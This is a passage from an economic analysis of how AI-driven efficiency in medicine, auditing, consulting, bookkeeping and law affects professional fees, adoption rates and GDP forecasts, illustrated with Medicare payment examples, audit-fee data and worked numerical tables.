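Scans are the clearest case of software and doctors doing overlapping work. Medicare can split the payment for a scan into a technical fee for the machine and staff and a professional fee for the doctor who interprets the images. AI that reads images mainly affects the work covered by the professional fee. For a CT scan of the arm without contrast dye, CMS proposed 1.00 work point for 2027, worth $32.63. That amount stays the same if AI lets the radiologist finish in half the time. The efficiency adjustment applies to radiology, but it changes a payment of this size by less than a dollar.

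Suppose a radiologist is paid $60 to read a scan, $40 of it for their work. AI halves the reading time, and the software company charges $40 per scan.

| What Medicare does | Reading fee | Payment for software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the practice pays for the software) | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Pays for the software separately | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Pays separately and halves the work points | $40 | $40 | $80 |
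| Halves the work points only | $40 | $0 | $40 |

At that price, a practice would buy the software to save time only if it could fill that time with enough extra scans. A separate payment for the software removes this obstacle but raises the bill by two thirds. Even if Medicare then cut the reading fee by the full value of the radiologist's saved time, the bill would still be a third higher than before. It would fall below its original level only if the software were cheaper or the reading fee were cut by more than the software payment.

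Under the present rules, an extra charge for software is more likely than a lower fee for the reading, because CMS can create a payment for software in a single yearly rule, while a lower reading fee has to wait for a review of each service. The extra charge may be worth paying if the software finds disease that a radiologist would have missed. If it only speeds up the reading, Medicare would pay more for the same result.

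Medicare has set a price for new technology before and later judged it too high. In 2019 it started paying for remote monitoring, in which devices at home send a patient's readings to the clinic. For 2027 CMS proposed much lower payments, because it now thinks the devices cost less than it had estimated. The cuts would start eight years after the payments did, and because of the 19% limit some would take several more years to phase in.

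### What patients see

Patients with ordinary Medicare usually pay 20% of the fee after a yearly deductible, and many have extra insurance that covers this share. On the $126.92 visit, the share is $25.38. In the procedure example, the efficiency adjustment lowers it by about 33 cents. If a fuller AI note moves a visit up one level, the share rises by $2 to $8, based on Trilliant's range of $10 to $40 for the fee increase. Doctors generally cannot make up for a fee cut by charging Medicare patients extra (Blake, 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*).

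From April 2027, CMS will let approved accountable care organisations, which are groups of providers that share in any savings they make for Medicare, reduce or waive patients' share of the cost for many services. This will save patients money, but it will also weaken or remove one of their few reasons to notice when a service is billed under a more expensive code.

A privately insured patient who has not yet met the deductible may pay the whole difference between two levels of visit, up to $40 on Trilliant's figures. Once the deductible is met, the insurer pays most of the difference and recovers the money through premiums, which employers largely pay in place of higher wages. An extra $4 on the average visit is hard for patients to notice in their premiums, which rise for many other reasons too.

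Patients are more likely to notice AI in how soon they can get an appointment than in the price. UCSF's doctors saw 2.8% more patients with an AI scribe, or about 560 extra visits a week across the 698 doctors who used one. Doctors may also look at their patients instead of at a screen, though they aren't paid extra for that.

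## Accounting: required audits and optional advice

A company, unlike a Medicare patient, negotiates its auditor's fee every year. If its shares trade on a stock exchange, it must buy a yearly audit, an independent check of its accounts, from a registered auditor. It can buy advice on strategy, technology or deals from anyone, or do without. The large accounting firms sell both audits and advice and have AI for both, so comparing the two should help show how much legal protection matters for prices.

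The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, gives 2024 income growth for the eight largest firms in its *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025).

| Firm | Audit income | Other income |
|---|---|---|
| EY | up 14% | down 5% |
| Deloitte | up 12% | no change |
| PwC | up 10% | up 1% |
| KPMG | up 5% | no change |
| RSM | up 17% | up 9% |
| Forvis Mazars | up 13% | up 5% |
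| Grant Thornton | up 12% | up 10% |
| BDO | up 8% | up 9% |

At the first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit income grew while other income stayed flat or fell. These figures reflect both prices and the amount of work, and "other" covers tax as well as consulting. The four smaller firms grew in both columns, so optional work was not weak everywhere.

### Few auditors to choose from

The law protects auditors by requiring some companies to buy an audit and by limiting who may sell one. In the EU, listed companies and other public-interest entities must be audited whatever their size, according to Accountancy Europe's *Audit exemption thresholds in Europe* (2026). In the US, a listed company's auditor must register with a public board that inspects its work.

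An audit ends with a signed opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. Investors rely on it partly because regulators can punish the firm that gave it. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) imposed £18.2 million in financial sanctions in 2025/26, and in December 2025 City AM, a London business newspaper, reported that the FRC was investigating EY over audit reports issued without authorisation. Software can do much of the testing behind an opinion, but a company cannot use it to audit itself, so it cannot bargain by threatening to bring the work in-house, as law firms' clients can.

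Large companies also have few firms to choose from. The Big Four earned 98% of the audit fees paid by the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 2024. All 29 of these companies that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another. Grant Thornton, then the fifth-largest British firm, stopped bidding for FTSE 350 audits in 2018 because it kept coming second in contests that cost it about £300,000 each, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

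Four sellers might be enough to bring margins down, since Bresnahan and Reiss found that most of the fall came with the second and third. But many companies have fewer than four real options. Independence rules stop an auditor from selling many kinds of advice to a company it audits, so a company that uses one Big Four firm as its auditor and two as advisers can invite only one other to bid for the audit, unless it gives up an adviser.

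### Audit fees over the past decade

Audit fees for FTSE 350 companies have roughly doubled in ten years. ACCA (2019), the accountants' professional body, put the total at more than £900 million, up from £676 million five years earlier. By 2024 it was £1.37 billion, according to the FRC. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade. The earliest figure leaves out companies that had not yet joined the index, so the true growth in fees was smaller. Much of that growth came before generative AI. ACCA explained that the Big Four had underestimated the cost of many audits and were asking for higher fees.

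American fees have risen too. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), a study of companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, puts audit fees at a record $18.7 billion in fiscal 2025. The 6,674 companies, the fewest in 20 years, paid an average of about $2.8 million each. *Audit* (Hood, 2026), an Accounting Today article, also describes higher fees and fewer clients.

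| Fiscal year | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | down 2.1% | Average audit fee |
| 2021 | up 2.9% | All audit fees |
| 2022 | up 11% | Average audit fee |
| 2023 | up 6.4% | Average audit fee, from a separate survey |
| 2024 | up 9% | Average audit fee |
| 2025 | up 7% | Average of all fees paid to the auditor, including tax work |

The 2020 figure comes from Murphy in Compliance Week, the 2021 figure from The Trusted Professional's *Audit Fees Rebound After COVID-Related Decline*, and the 2022 figure from Brasseur (2023) in *AA report*. The 2023 figure comes from FERF (2024), the research arm of an association of finance executives, and the 2024 figure from *Audit Fees* (2025). These figures should not be multiplied together, because averages for the same year can differ between reports. Ideagen's 2025 edition gives an average of $3.26 million for 2024, while its 2026 edition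 gives $3.14 million.

Inflation is one of several things, other than a higher price for the same audit, that push these averages up. Ideagen's average of $3.36 million for all fees in 2025 implies a total of about $22.4 billion, 19% more than the $18.9 billion that The Trusted Professional reports for 2021. Consumer prices rose by about the same percentage, so American companies together paid their auditors roughly as much in real terms as they had four years earlier, though there were fewer companies paying.

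When small companies leave the stock market, the average audit fee rises even if no company's fee changes, just as a changing mix of work can raise a law firm's average rate.

Companies also grow, and a bigger company needs a bigger audit. In 2022 the average fee rose 11%, but Brasseur reports that fees per million dollars of client revenue fell 6%, to their lowest since 2014. That fall isn't clear evidence of a price cut, because inflation had raised revenues quickly and large companies pay less per dollar of revenue. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving* found that companies with revenue of $1–5 billion paid an average of 0.116% of it for their audit, and those above $5 billion paid 0.057%. At those rates, a company with $4 billion in revenue and one with $8 billion would both pay about $4.6 million.

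Audits have changed as well. In FERF's survey covering 2023, 57% of companies said they had put more work into supporting the audit than they had the year before, most often because their internal financial controls had changed. Viana, Francis and Gale, analysts at the research company Gartner, found that 68% of companies named inflation as the main cause of that year's fee increases.

Nobody can say exactly how the price of an unchanged audit moved, but it probably kept up with inflation, and there is no sign that it fell. Fees fell in only one year, 2020, which is evidence that lower costs for auditors can lead to lower fees. Audit Analytics, the source of most of these figures, attributed the drop to remote work and less travel. Every client could see that saving, because auditors were not coming to the office.

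### Where the saved hours go

Auditors can also use the time they save to test more. Suppose an auditor checks 60 invoices at ten minutes each, which takes ten hours. If AI cuts each check to two minutes, the auditor can finish in two hours or check 300 invoices in ten. Checking 300 is more likely to catch an error, but the client's bill stays the same.

Inspectors push auditors towards larger samples. In a 2025 survey summarised by Thomson Reuters, audit regulators around the world reported finding fault with 292 (35%) of the 836 audits of listed companies they had inspected. A finding means that the auditor did not gather enough suitable evidence, although the accounts may still be right. Inspectors can criticise a firm for testing too little but have no reason to criticise it for charging too much. A partner who uses AI to do the same testing in fewer hours and cuts the fee therefore takes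 a risk, while the client saves money.

The firms mostly describe AI as a way to improve audits. KPMG told the Financial Times that AI's most likely and most powerful effect would be better quality, and Cohn (2026), in *EY leverages AI for audit*, reports that EY is using it to make audits more thorough. Clients are less sure. The 95 finance executives who answered FERF's latest survey, between September 2025 and January 2026, were evenly split on whether AI had improved audit quality, and some were asking where the savings were going.

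Regulators can also resist other ways to save money, such as offshoring. Umesh (2026), in *Big Four’s offshore audit model draws scrutiny from UK regulator*, reports the FRC's concern that overseas staff are doing work that needs more judgment. If regulators had the same concern about AI, firms would need more expensive people to supervise it.

The best-known study of AI and audit fees predates generative AI. Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, used about 310,000 CVs to find out how many AI specialists the 36 largest audit firms employed. They then compared firms that had invested more with firms that had invested less. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical-sized gap between firms, went with:

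- a 5% lower chance that a client would later have to correct its accounts
- a 0.9% lower audit fee
- 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years, and 7.1% fewer after four

Most of the benefit seems to have gone to audit quality and to the firms. If staff pay is half of a firm's costs, 7.1% fewer staff would cut costs by about 3.5%, roughly four times the fall in fees. This comparison is rough because AI specialists cost money and the staff cuts came later than the fee change. The firms that invested most may also have differed in other ways. Audit partners interviewed for the study said quality was their main aim and efficiency came second, which fits the results. The AI of that period mostly looked for unusual entries in a company's records. Today's models can also read contracts and draft much of the audit file, so the savings should be larger now, though the study cannot show who will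 get them.

### Clients who bargain

KPMG's 14% cut in its own audit fee is the clearest case of a client using AI to argue for a lower price, but details in the Irish Times make it less typical than it looks. The client was KPMG International, the London body that coordinates the national KPMG firms, and Michaela Peisger, who led the talks, had been an audit partner for years. The $357,000 fee was about an eighth of the average for American listed companies. Many firms outside the Big Four could do an audit that small, so the threat to leave was credible. KPMG would have paid in pounds, which were a few percent stronger against the dollar in 2025 than in 2024, so its actual saving was probably a little more than 14%.

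A large company can bargain in the same way if it is willing to invite rival auditors to bid. At least one respondent to FERF's survey ran a formal competition, kept its existing auditor and still cut its fee by 25–30%, so the old fee must have been well above what the auditor was willing to accept. The cut was twice KPMG's, and FERF does not attribute it to AI. One or two cases are weak evidence of how many other companies are overpaying, but 51% of respondents had kept the same auditor for more than a decade, and two thirds were not considering a change.

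Audits seem to become more expensive as auditors get to know a client, although KPMG argued that this familiarity should reduce the time they need. Hospitality Net's *The Price of Auditor Experience* describes a study of listed companies in 14 western European countries between 2012 and 2019. The study found higher fees where the audit partner had served longer, and the link was much stronger in countries where companies disclose less. The researchers think clients there are paying for a partner whom investors trust. Partners may also find it easier to raise fees for clients who have stopped considering other auditors.

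### Discounts on advice

Consulting clients have begun to get explicit discounts for AI use. Revium, an Australian advisory firm, says that companies are writing 10% price reductions into contracts where consultants use AI to work faster with fewer people. Revium competes with the large firms and may have an interest in reporting this, but others report similar pressure. The Swedish article *Konsulter blir överflödiga när bolag tar hem arbetet* (Stenlund, 2026) describes companies around the world demanding lower prices, smaller teams and new forms of payment. These companies can now do parts of large IT projects themselves. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) names Accenture and the Big Four as the firms under most pressure.

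A 10% discount can leave the consultant with much of the saving from AI. If a $1 million project used to cost the firm $700,000 and AI cuts that to $500,000, the client gets $100,000 of the $200,000 saving, a pass-through of 50%. The firm's margin rises from 30% of the price to 44%.

PwC wants to charge for the value of its advice instead of the time it takes, arguing partly that AI tools and training cost money. Firms across the industry will find that hard if clients doubt the value. City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups* cites research in which only 49% of clients thought consulting projects were worth more than they had paid, and 22% were unsure what they were getting.

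The firms are also trying to sell services that clients can't easily compare or replace. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) describes multi-year contracts to run a client's back office, which some firms hope will bring in a fifth of consulting revenue within a few years. Like a fixed fee, a long contract protects a firm's income from yearly haggling. But PwC's US head, Paul Griggs, has talked about a cheap subscription that would let clients consult the firm's expertise through AI, according to the FT's *Will the IT consulting share price rout ever end?*. That would be a price cut for companies that can't afford a PwC team.

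AI seems to be reducing the need for labour in both the accounting and consulting sides of these firms. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firm is hiring fewer junior accountants as well as fewer junior consultants in the US. Yet only consulting clients seem to be getting discounts routinely.

### Is the licence the reason?

Auditors, unlike consultants, need a licence, but the evidence that this keeps audit fees from falling is weaker than it looks.

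Consulting was in trouble before clients began asking for AI discounts. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Reshape Consulting Workforce, Strategy With Rare Layoffs* (2024) reports that demand for advice on deals dried up in 2023 and that the Big Four shed thousands of jobs, mostly consultants in the US and UK. Governments then cut back too, and Axios' *AI and Trump put consulting firms under pressure* (2025) lists both lost federal contracts and AI as causes of the pressure on firms in America. Weak demand probably explains more of the 2024 income gap in the first table than AI does, because companies can postpone a reorganisation in a bad year but not an audit.

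Some work that requires no licence, such as strategic advice, has also done well. According to the news aggregator Particle's *EY UK Posts Modest Growth as Record Profits Lift Partner Pay*, EY's British strategy and deals business grew 10% in its 2025 financial year, while the division that does audits grew 3% and consulting revenue fell 6%.

Audit firms outside the Big Four have the legal right to audit a FTSE 100 company, but most lack the staff, specialists and reputation to do it. The FRC says even the larger ones struggle to match the Big Four's access to investment. It counted 40 audit firms active in 2024 among British companies that matter most to the public, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. The firms outside the Big Four did 40% of these audits, up from 22% in 2020, but earned only about 9% of the fees. AI might help smaller firms compete for large audits if it lets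 them check a huge company's records without hundreds of juniors. It might instead strengthen the biggest firms, because they can spread the cost of building AI systems over more clients.

The legal duty to buy an audit probably does more to hold up its price than the rule that only licensed firms can sell one. The duty keeps demand steady in bad years and stops clients from doing the work themselves. A better test would follow companies that no longer have to buy an audit. EU law no longer requires small companies to have one, though member states still can, and Accountancy Europe reports that the EU recently raised its size limits by 25% to allow for inflation. Some companies just under the new limits will keep buying audits from the same licensed firms. If their fees fall compared with those of companies just above the limits, the duty to buy was holding the price up.

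### Bookkeeping and small companies

Small companies buy most of their accounting in a market with neither protection. In the US anyone may sell bookkeeping (recording sales, bills and wages), and tax preparation is as open for small companies as for households. Owners can also do both themselves with software.

Suppose a bookkeeper charges $400 a month for eight hours' work, and AI halves the time. A newcomer willing to work for $50 an hour could offer the same service for about $220, including perhaps $20 for software. The established bookkeeper can keep charging $400, and earn almost $100 an hour, only until clients hear about the cheaper offer. To match it without losing income, the bookkeeper would need twice as many clients. The theory predicts lower prices most clearly in this market, and much of the saving may come from owners who stop paying a bookkeeper at all.

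Bookkeeping fees could fall more slowly because changing bookkeepers means handing over years of records, and a client may put up with a high fee to avoid the trouble. An owner might also pay extra for someone experienced, since mistakes tend to surface late, for example when the tax office writes. In the Stanford study, junior accountants too readily accepted entries that the software had marked as doubtful. Good data on bookkeeping fees are scarce, so it is too early to say how far prices have moved.

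Small companies that need an audit, often because a lender wants one, by contrast have fewer firms to choose from. The number of registered audit firms in the UK fell from 5,007 in 2020 to 3,760 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Big Four Lean on Audit Revenue as Consulting Remains Slow* (2025), partly because mid-sized firms have been merging. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports that applications to register rose 25.5% in 2024, but even more firms gave up their registration. The FRC was concerned enough to start a study of small companies' access to audits, which is looking at the burden of regulation and the effect of investment in technology. Owners unhappy with the price can replace a bookkeeper within days, but may have to search much harder for another auditor.

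## How unchanged prices affect the speed of AI adoption

A bookkeeper who still charges $400 a month after AI has halved the work has a strong incentive to keep using AI. But the client has no reason to order more bookkeeping, because it costs as much as before. Unchanged prices therefore encourage sellers to adopt AI while slowing growth in the amount of service it helps to produce.

How fast AI seems to be spreading depends on what we measure. Adoption by firms is the share of firms that use AI at all. Depth of use is how much of their work firms do with it, which surveys usually approximate by asking how often people use it. Growth in service volume is the change in how many cases, visits or sets of accounts clients receive.

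Suppose a town has 50 accounting firms, and each prepares 200 sets of accounts a year at $1,000 a set. AI saves $200 on each set and costs a firm $5,000 a year, so a firm that keeps its price earns an extra $35,000 a year. After three years, 48 firms use AI for all their accounts, so 96% of firms have adopted it and it helps prepare 96% of the town's accounts. But clients still pay $1,000 a set and still buy 10,000 sets a year.

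The price affects how much work clients buy more than how many firms adopt AI. If competition had cut the price to $800 and the elasticity of demand were 1, clients would buy 12,500 sets, a quarter more. Probably just as many firms would have adopted AI, because a firm without it would earn $200 less on each set than its rivals. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which covers the publisher's own survey of more than 700 lawyers, gives competition as the main reason law firms adopt AI. Firms that bill by the hour and are short of work are an exception, because every hour they save reduces their income.

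### Adoption and depth in three professions

Most of the current figures come from companies that sell to the people they survey. Bloomberg Law and Thomson Reuters both sell research tools to lawyers, and Thomson Reuters also sells tax software. 8am (2026) sells payment and practice-management software, and it surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. Law360, a legal news publisher, reports a survey of its field in *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). The figures for doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 doctors answered in January and February. The figures for accountants come mainly from Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people in several professions.

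| Group and survey | Adoption | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at law firms (Law360) | 70% use AI at least weekly | 47% use it three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025 |
| Legal professionals (8am) | 69% use general AI tools, up from 31%; 46% of firms have adopted them | 42% use tools made for legal work |
| Doctors (American Medical Association) | 72% use AI for at least one purpose | 2.3 purposes on average, out of 17 |
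| Tax firms (Thomson Reuters) | 34% say their firm uses generative AI | 53% of users in tax and accounting prepare returns with it |

According to the summary of the doctors' survey, over 80% use AI, but that figure includes the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The average number of purposes doctors use AI for has doubled since 2023, perhaps partly because the 2026 questionnaire listed two more purposes than the previous one. Doctors most often use AI to summarise medical research (39%), and only 17% use it to help with a diagnosis.

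Many professionals use AI often without reorganising their work around it. In a survey from March and April 2026, 74% of 1,816 professionals used AI several times a week, but the payoff lagged behind (Legaltech Monitor, *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap*, 2026). In 2025, 29% of respondents to the other Thomson Reuters survey expected generative AI to be central to their work within a year, but a year later the share who said it was central had risen by only three percentage points.

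The volume of legal services bought has grown much more slowly than legal professionals' use of AI. Zhang and colleagues adjust spending on legal services for changes in legal prices to estimate roughly how much clients buy. Based on their figures, businesses bought about 4% more in 2025 than in 2023, and household purchases grew about as much. Within that period, the share of legal professionals using general AI tools more than doubled in one year. But if the price indexes mostly follow hourly rates, they don't account for any extra work that lawyers now finish in an hour, and volume has grown faster than these estimates.

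The UCSF doctors who used AI scribes saw 2.8% more patients. A listed company must buy one audit a year whatever the fee, so even a large price cut would add few audits. These figures fit the example of the town, but unchanged prices may not be the cause, because companies may not want many more contracts at any price.

### Law firms whose clients forbid AI

Among large American law firms, those with the most power over their prices seem to be furthest behind in adopting AI, which suggests that keeping the savings is not the main reason to adopt it. Zhang and colleagues matched the revenue of 41 firms with their ratings for AI integration in Chambers Associate, a guide for junior lawyers. Average revenue per lawyer was $1.30 million in the top tier and rose with each step down the ratings, to $1.61 million in the lowest.

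The link is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The ratings reflect junior lawyers' opinions, not hours saved. The top-tier firms were also the largest, with about 2,000 lawyers on average, so they may be ahead because they can spread the cost of AI over more work.

Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, the bans that clients in their model place on AI in valuable matters. Clients allow AI up to this limit:

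largest amount at stake = benefit from AI / expected loss per dollar at stake

Suppose AI is worth $20,000 to a client on any legal matter, and the client expects its mistakes and leaks to cost 0.1% of the amount at stake. The expected losses exceed the benefit when more than $20 million is at stake, so the client allows AI in a $5 million contract dispute and forbids it in a $500 million merger.

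Such bans make AI less worthwhile for the leading firms. Suppose AI costs a firm $2 million a year and saves $50 for each hour of work on which clients allow it. If the firm bills 100,000 hours a year, it saves $3 million when clients allow AI on 60% of those hours, but only $1 million when they allow it on 20%. At 20%, the firm loses money by adopting AI, even if it keeps all the savings.

Unchanged prices may make the bans stricter. Zhang and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows from their formula. If the client expected a $20,000 benefit, mostly from a lower bill, but the firm keeps the saving, the client's benefit might shrink to $5,000. The limit then falls from $20 million to $5 million, and the firm loses permission to use AI on everything in between. A firm that shares its savings with clients may therefore be allowed to use AI on more of its work.

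Some clients do restrict AI. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 40% of professionals said that some clients had told them to use AI and others had told them not to. The claim that these bans fall on the most valuable matters is still an assumption of the model.

### Slow institutions and fast chatbots

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper on legal services with Curl, have a general theory of why AI spreads slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers improve AI models, companies build products with them, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it needs many people to act together.

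Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will be gradual even if models improve quickly, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Curl and colleagues argue that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products, because firms need time to change how they work and to train people. Lawyers and clients will also need time to understand a contract, even if AI drafted it in seconds.

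Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about how deeply people use AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, include an August 2024 estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5–3.5% of work hours on it. Use has deepened since. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the share of doctors using AI to help with diagnosis rose by just one point between 2023 and 2024, to 12%. It has since risen faster, to 17% in the 2026 survey, but most doctors still do not use AI this way.

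*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot. The group's larger disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if it does.

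There is good evidence that professionals and other workers use chatbots without waiting for their employers. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% had official subscriptions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which covers November 2025 to January 2026, found workers using AI in some American firms that had not adopted it. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), an article on the 8am survey, reports that most law firms had no formal AI policy or training programme. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that generative AI spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer had.

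Unofficial use does little to lower prices, however, because a firm cannot pass on a saving it does not know about. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reports that 42% of office workers used generative AI at work and that a third of them kept it secret. If a salaried accountant secretly uses AI to finish a six-hour job in two hours, the accountant gains four free hours, but the firm pays the same salary and the client pays the same fee.

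The AI Futures Project is right about how quickly individuals have taken up AI, and the 2026 surveys strengthen its case. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the volume of professional services better so far, but the volume figures leave out people who ask a chatbot instead of a professional. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans were using generative AI at work or at home in May 2026. Some of them now use it to bring lawsuits without a lawyer. They pay almost nothing for the help, and they can get it without any law firm adopting AI or cutting its fees.

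### High margins attract newcomers

Sellers who keep the savings from AI also make it easier for others to undercut them. Suppose established firms charge $3,000 for a contract review that costs $2,000 to do. A newcomer has fixed costs of $500,000 a year and must charge $500 less to attract clients.

| Situation | Newcomer's price | Cost per review | Reviews needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
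| Before AI | $2,500 | $2,000 | 1,000 |
| After AI, established firms still charge $3,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 | 334 |
| After AI, established firms charge $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 | 1,000 |

When established firms hold their prices, the newcomer needs only a third as many clients. Unchanged prices may therefore slow the growth of volume for a few years, then speed it up once newcomers arrive and compete on price. The speed-up may not happen if newcomers don't compete on price. New estate agents, for example, mostly charged the same commission as everyone else.

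#### Law firms built around AI

Most states restrict who can own a law firm, which holds back firms built around AI because they need investors to pay for their software. Arizona has authorized many more firms since it dropped those restrictions, though not all of them are built around AI.

Newcomers do not yet seem to have taken enough work from established firms to push prices down, since those firms' hours and rates were both still rising in 2026. It is unclear how far newcomers undercut them, because the price data that Zhang and colleagues use cover established firms. An AI-based service can charge very little when the law lets it work without a professional's approval. In Utah, for example, Doctronic renews prescriptions for $4. AI-based law firms should find it easiest to win routine work, because clients who forbid AI on their most valuable matters will presumably not hire a firm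 that depends on it.

#### Investors in accounting firms

Private equity funds have bought into American accounting firms in recent years. They usually take the tax and consulting business and leave the audits to a separate firm that licensed accountants control. The funds can pay for AI that a partnership might put off buying, so these deals probably speed up adoption.

Lower fees are less likely when an investor buys an existing firm than when a new firm enters the market. Buying a firm adds no competitor, and merging several removes some. The investor also wants AI to raise profits, which a price cut would reduce unless it brought in enough new clients. A new firm has no existing clients to overcharge, so it has more reason to offer a low price.

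#### Clients that do the work themselves

In-house lawyers have the simplest reason to adopt AI, because their employer keeps the whole saving. They also seem to use it more often than lawyers at outside firms. In the Law360 survey, 56% of in-house lawyers used AI three or more times a week, compared with 47% at law firms.

This has not led companies to hire more lawyers. In 2024 companies employed 13.6% fewer lawyers than the trend of the 2010s predicted, while law firms employed 4.1% more, according to Zhang and colleagues. Industries that used more AI also did not hire more in-house lawyers than other industries. But employment may be a poor measure of how much work companies do in-house, since a team with AI can take on more work without growing. If in-house teams were doing that on a large scale, outside firms should be losing hours, but demand for their litigation and employment-law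 work was still strong in the third quarter of 2026.

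## What slow price falls mean for economic forecasts

Economists who forecast how much AI will add to a country's output rarely model professional fees. Most add up the savings they expect on individual tasks without asking whether sellers will pass those savings on. Whether they do matters less for total output than how professionals use the hours they save.

### Adding up the savings

The usual method rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small change in the cost of producing something:

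percentage gain in GDP ≈ (spending on the service / GDP) × percentage of its cost saved

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example of the opposite case, in which productivity falls. When a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, the formula predicts that output falls by 2%. The full calculation gives a fall of 2.2%. The two figures differ because the formula is exact only for tiny changes.

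Spending here includes what businesses buy from each other, since a cheaper contract lowers the cost of whatever the client makes. The revenue figures for lawyers and accountants are official figures republished in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, as *Total Revenue for 5411* and *Total Revenue for 5412* respectively. The figure for doctors is for 2024 and comes from Hardiman (2026), *National health expenditures, 2024*. US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, based on the quarterly figures in the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026). The last column assumes that AI frees labour and other resources worth 15% of what clients pay.

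| Service | Yearly spending | Share of GDP | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | $446 billion | 1.4% | 0.22% |
| Accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll | $220 billion | 0.7% | 0.11% |
| Doctors' services | $829 billion | 2.8% | 0.42% |
| Together | $1.5 trillion | about 5% | 0.75% |

If the savings took ten years to arrive, they would add less than 0.08% a year. Health care as a whole would count for much more. It made up 18.4% of GDP in 2025, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, so the same saving there would be worth about 2.8% of GDP.

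The shares also limit how much professional fees can affect inflation. Average prices would end the ten years roughly 0.75% lower than otherwise if sellers passed on the whole 15%, with no direct effect if they passed on nothing. A forecaster who is completely wrong about pass-through in these three services would therefore misjudge yearly inflation by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Savings that sellers keep and hours that nobody needed

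A saving that a firm keeps as profit is a transfer from the client to the firm. The economy still gains, because the same service takes less labour and the freed labour can produce something else. In the town from the previous section, accountants prepare 10,000 sets of accounts a year at $1,000 each, and AI saves $200 on each set. Suppose the old price only just covered costs.

If the price stays at $1,000, the firms gain $2 million a year. If it falls to $800, clients get that $2 million instead and buy 2,500 more sets. Those extra sets are worth between $800 and $1,000 each to their buyers and cost $800 each to prepare, so they add about $250,000 to the total gain. The town therefore loses about a ninth of the possible gain if the price stays at $1,000. The loss would be larger if the old price had already included a markup, because clients would then have been buying too little from the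 start.

The gain from automation shrinks when professionals use the time it saves to cancel out each other's work. If AI saves 15% of legal costs, it frees about $67 billion worth of resources a year. If lawyers spend half of the freed time answering extra filings from the other side, as they might in an escalating lawsuit, the gain falls to about $33 billion, and no one receives the rest. Unneeded services reduce the gain in the same way. A doctor, for example, may use ten saved minutes for a test that the patient did not need.

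A forecast based on Hulten's theorem assumes that all the freed resources go to good use. The statistics later used to check it can look quite different depending on what happens to those resources.

| What happens to the saving | Who is better off | What GDP figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Clients pay less and the freed staff do other work | Clients | The full gain |
| Firms keep the price and the freed staff do other work | Firms | Nearly the full gain, as higher profits |
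| Companies' lawyers file more against each other | Nobody | No gain, because legal work is a cost to the companies |
| Doctors bill for services that patients did not need | Doctors | A gain that patients never received |
| Professionals work shorter hours for the same pay | Professionals | No gain, because GDP leaves out rest |

Unchanged fees therefore fit the second, third and fifth rows, which have very different consequences. Profits help to distinguish them. If firms were keeping the savings, profit per lawyer should rise for the same mix of work, whereas if the hours were wasted, it should stay about the same. But the boom in demand for lawyers in 2025 also raised profits, so that year's rise does not show whether firms were keeping the savings.

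### How statisticians measure the price

Statisticians cannot measure legal advice in physical units, so they estimate its real output by dividing revenue by a price index, which removes the effect of price changes. If the index rises too fast, the estimate of real output will be too low.

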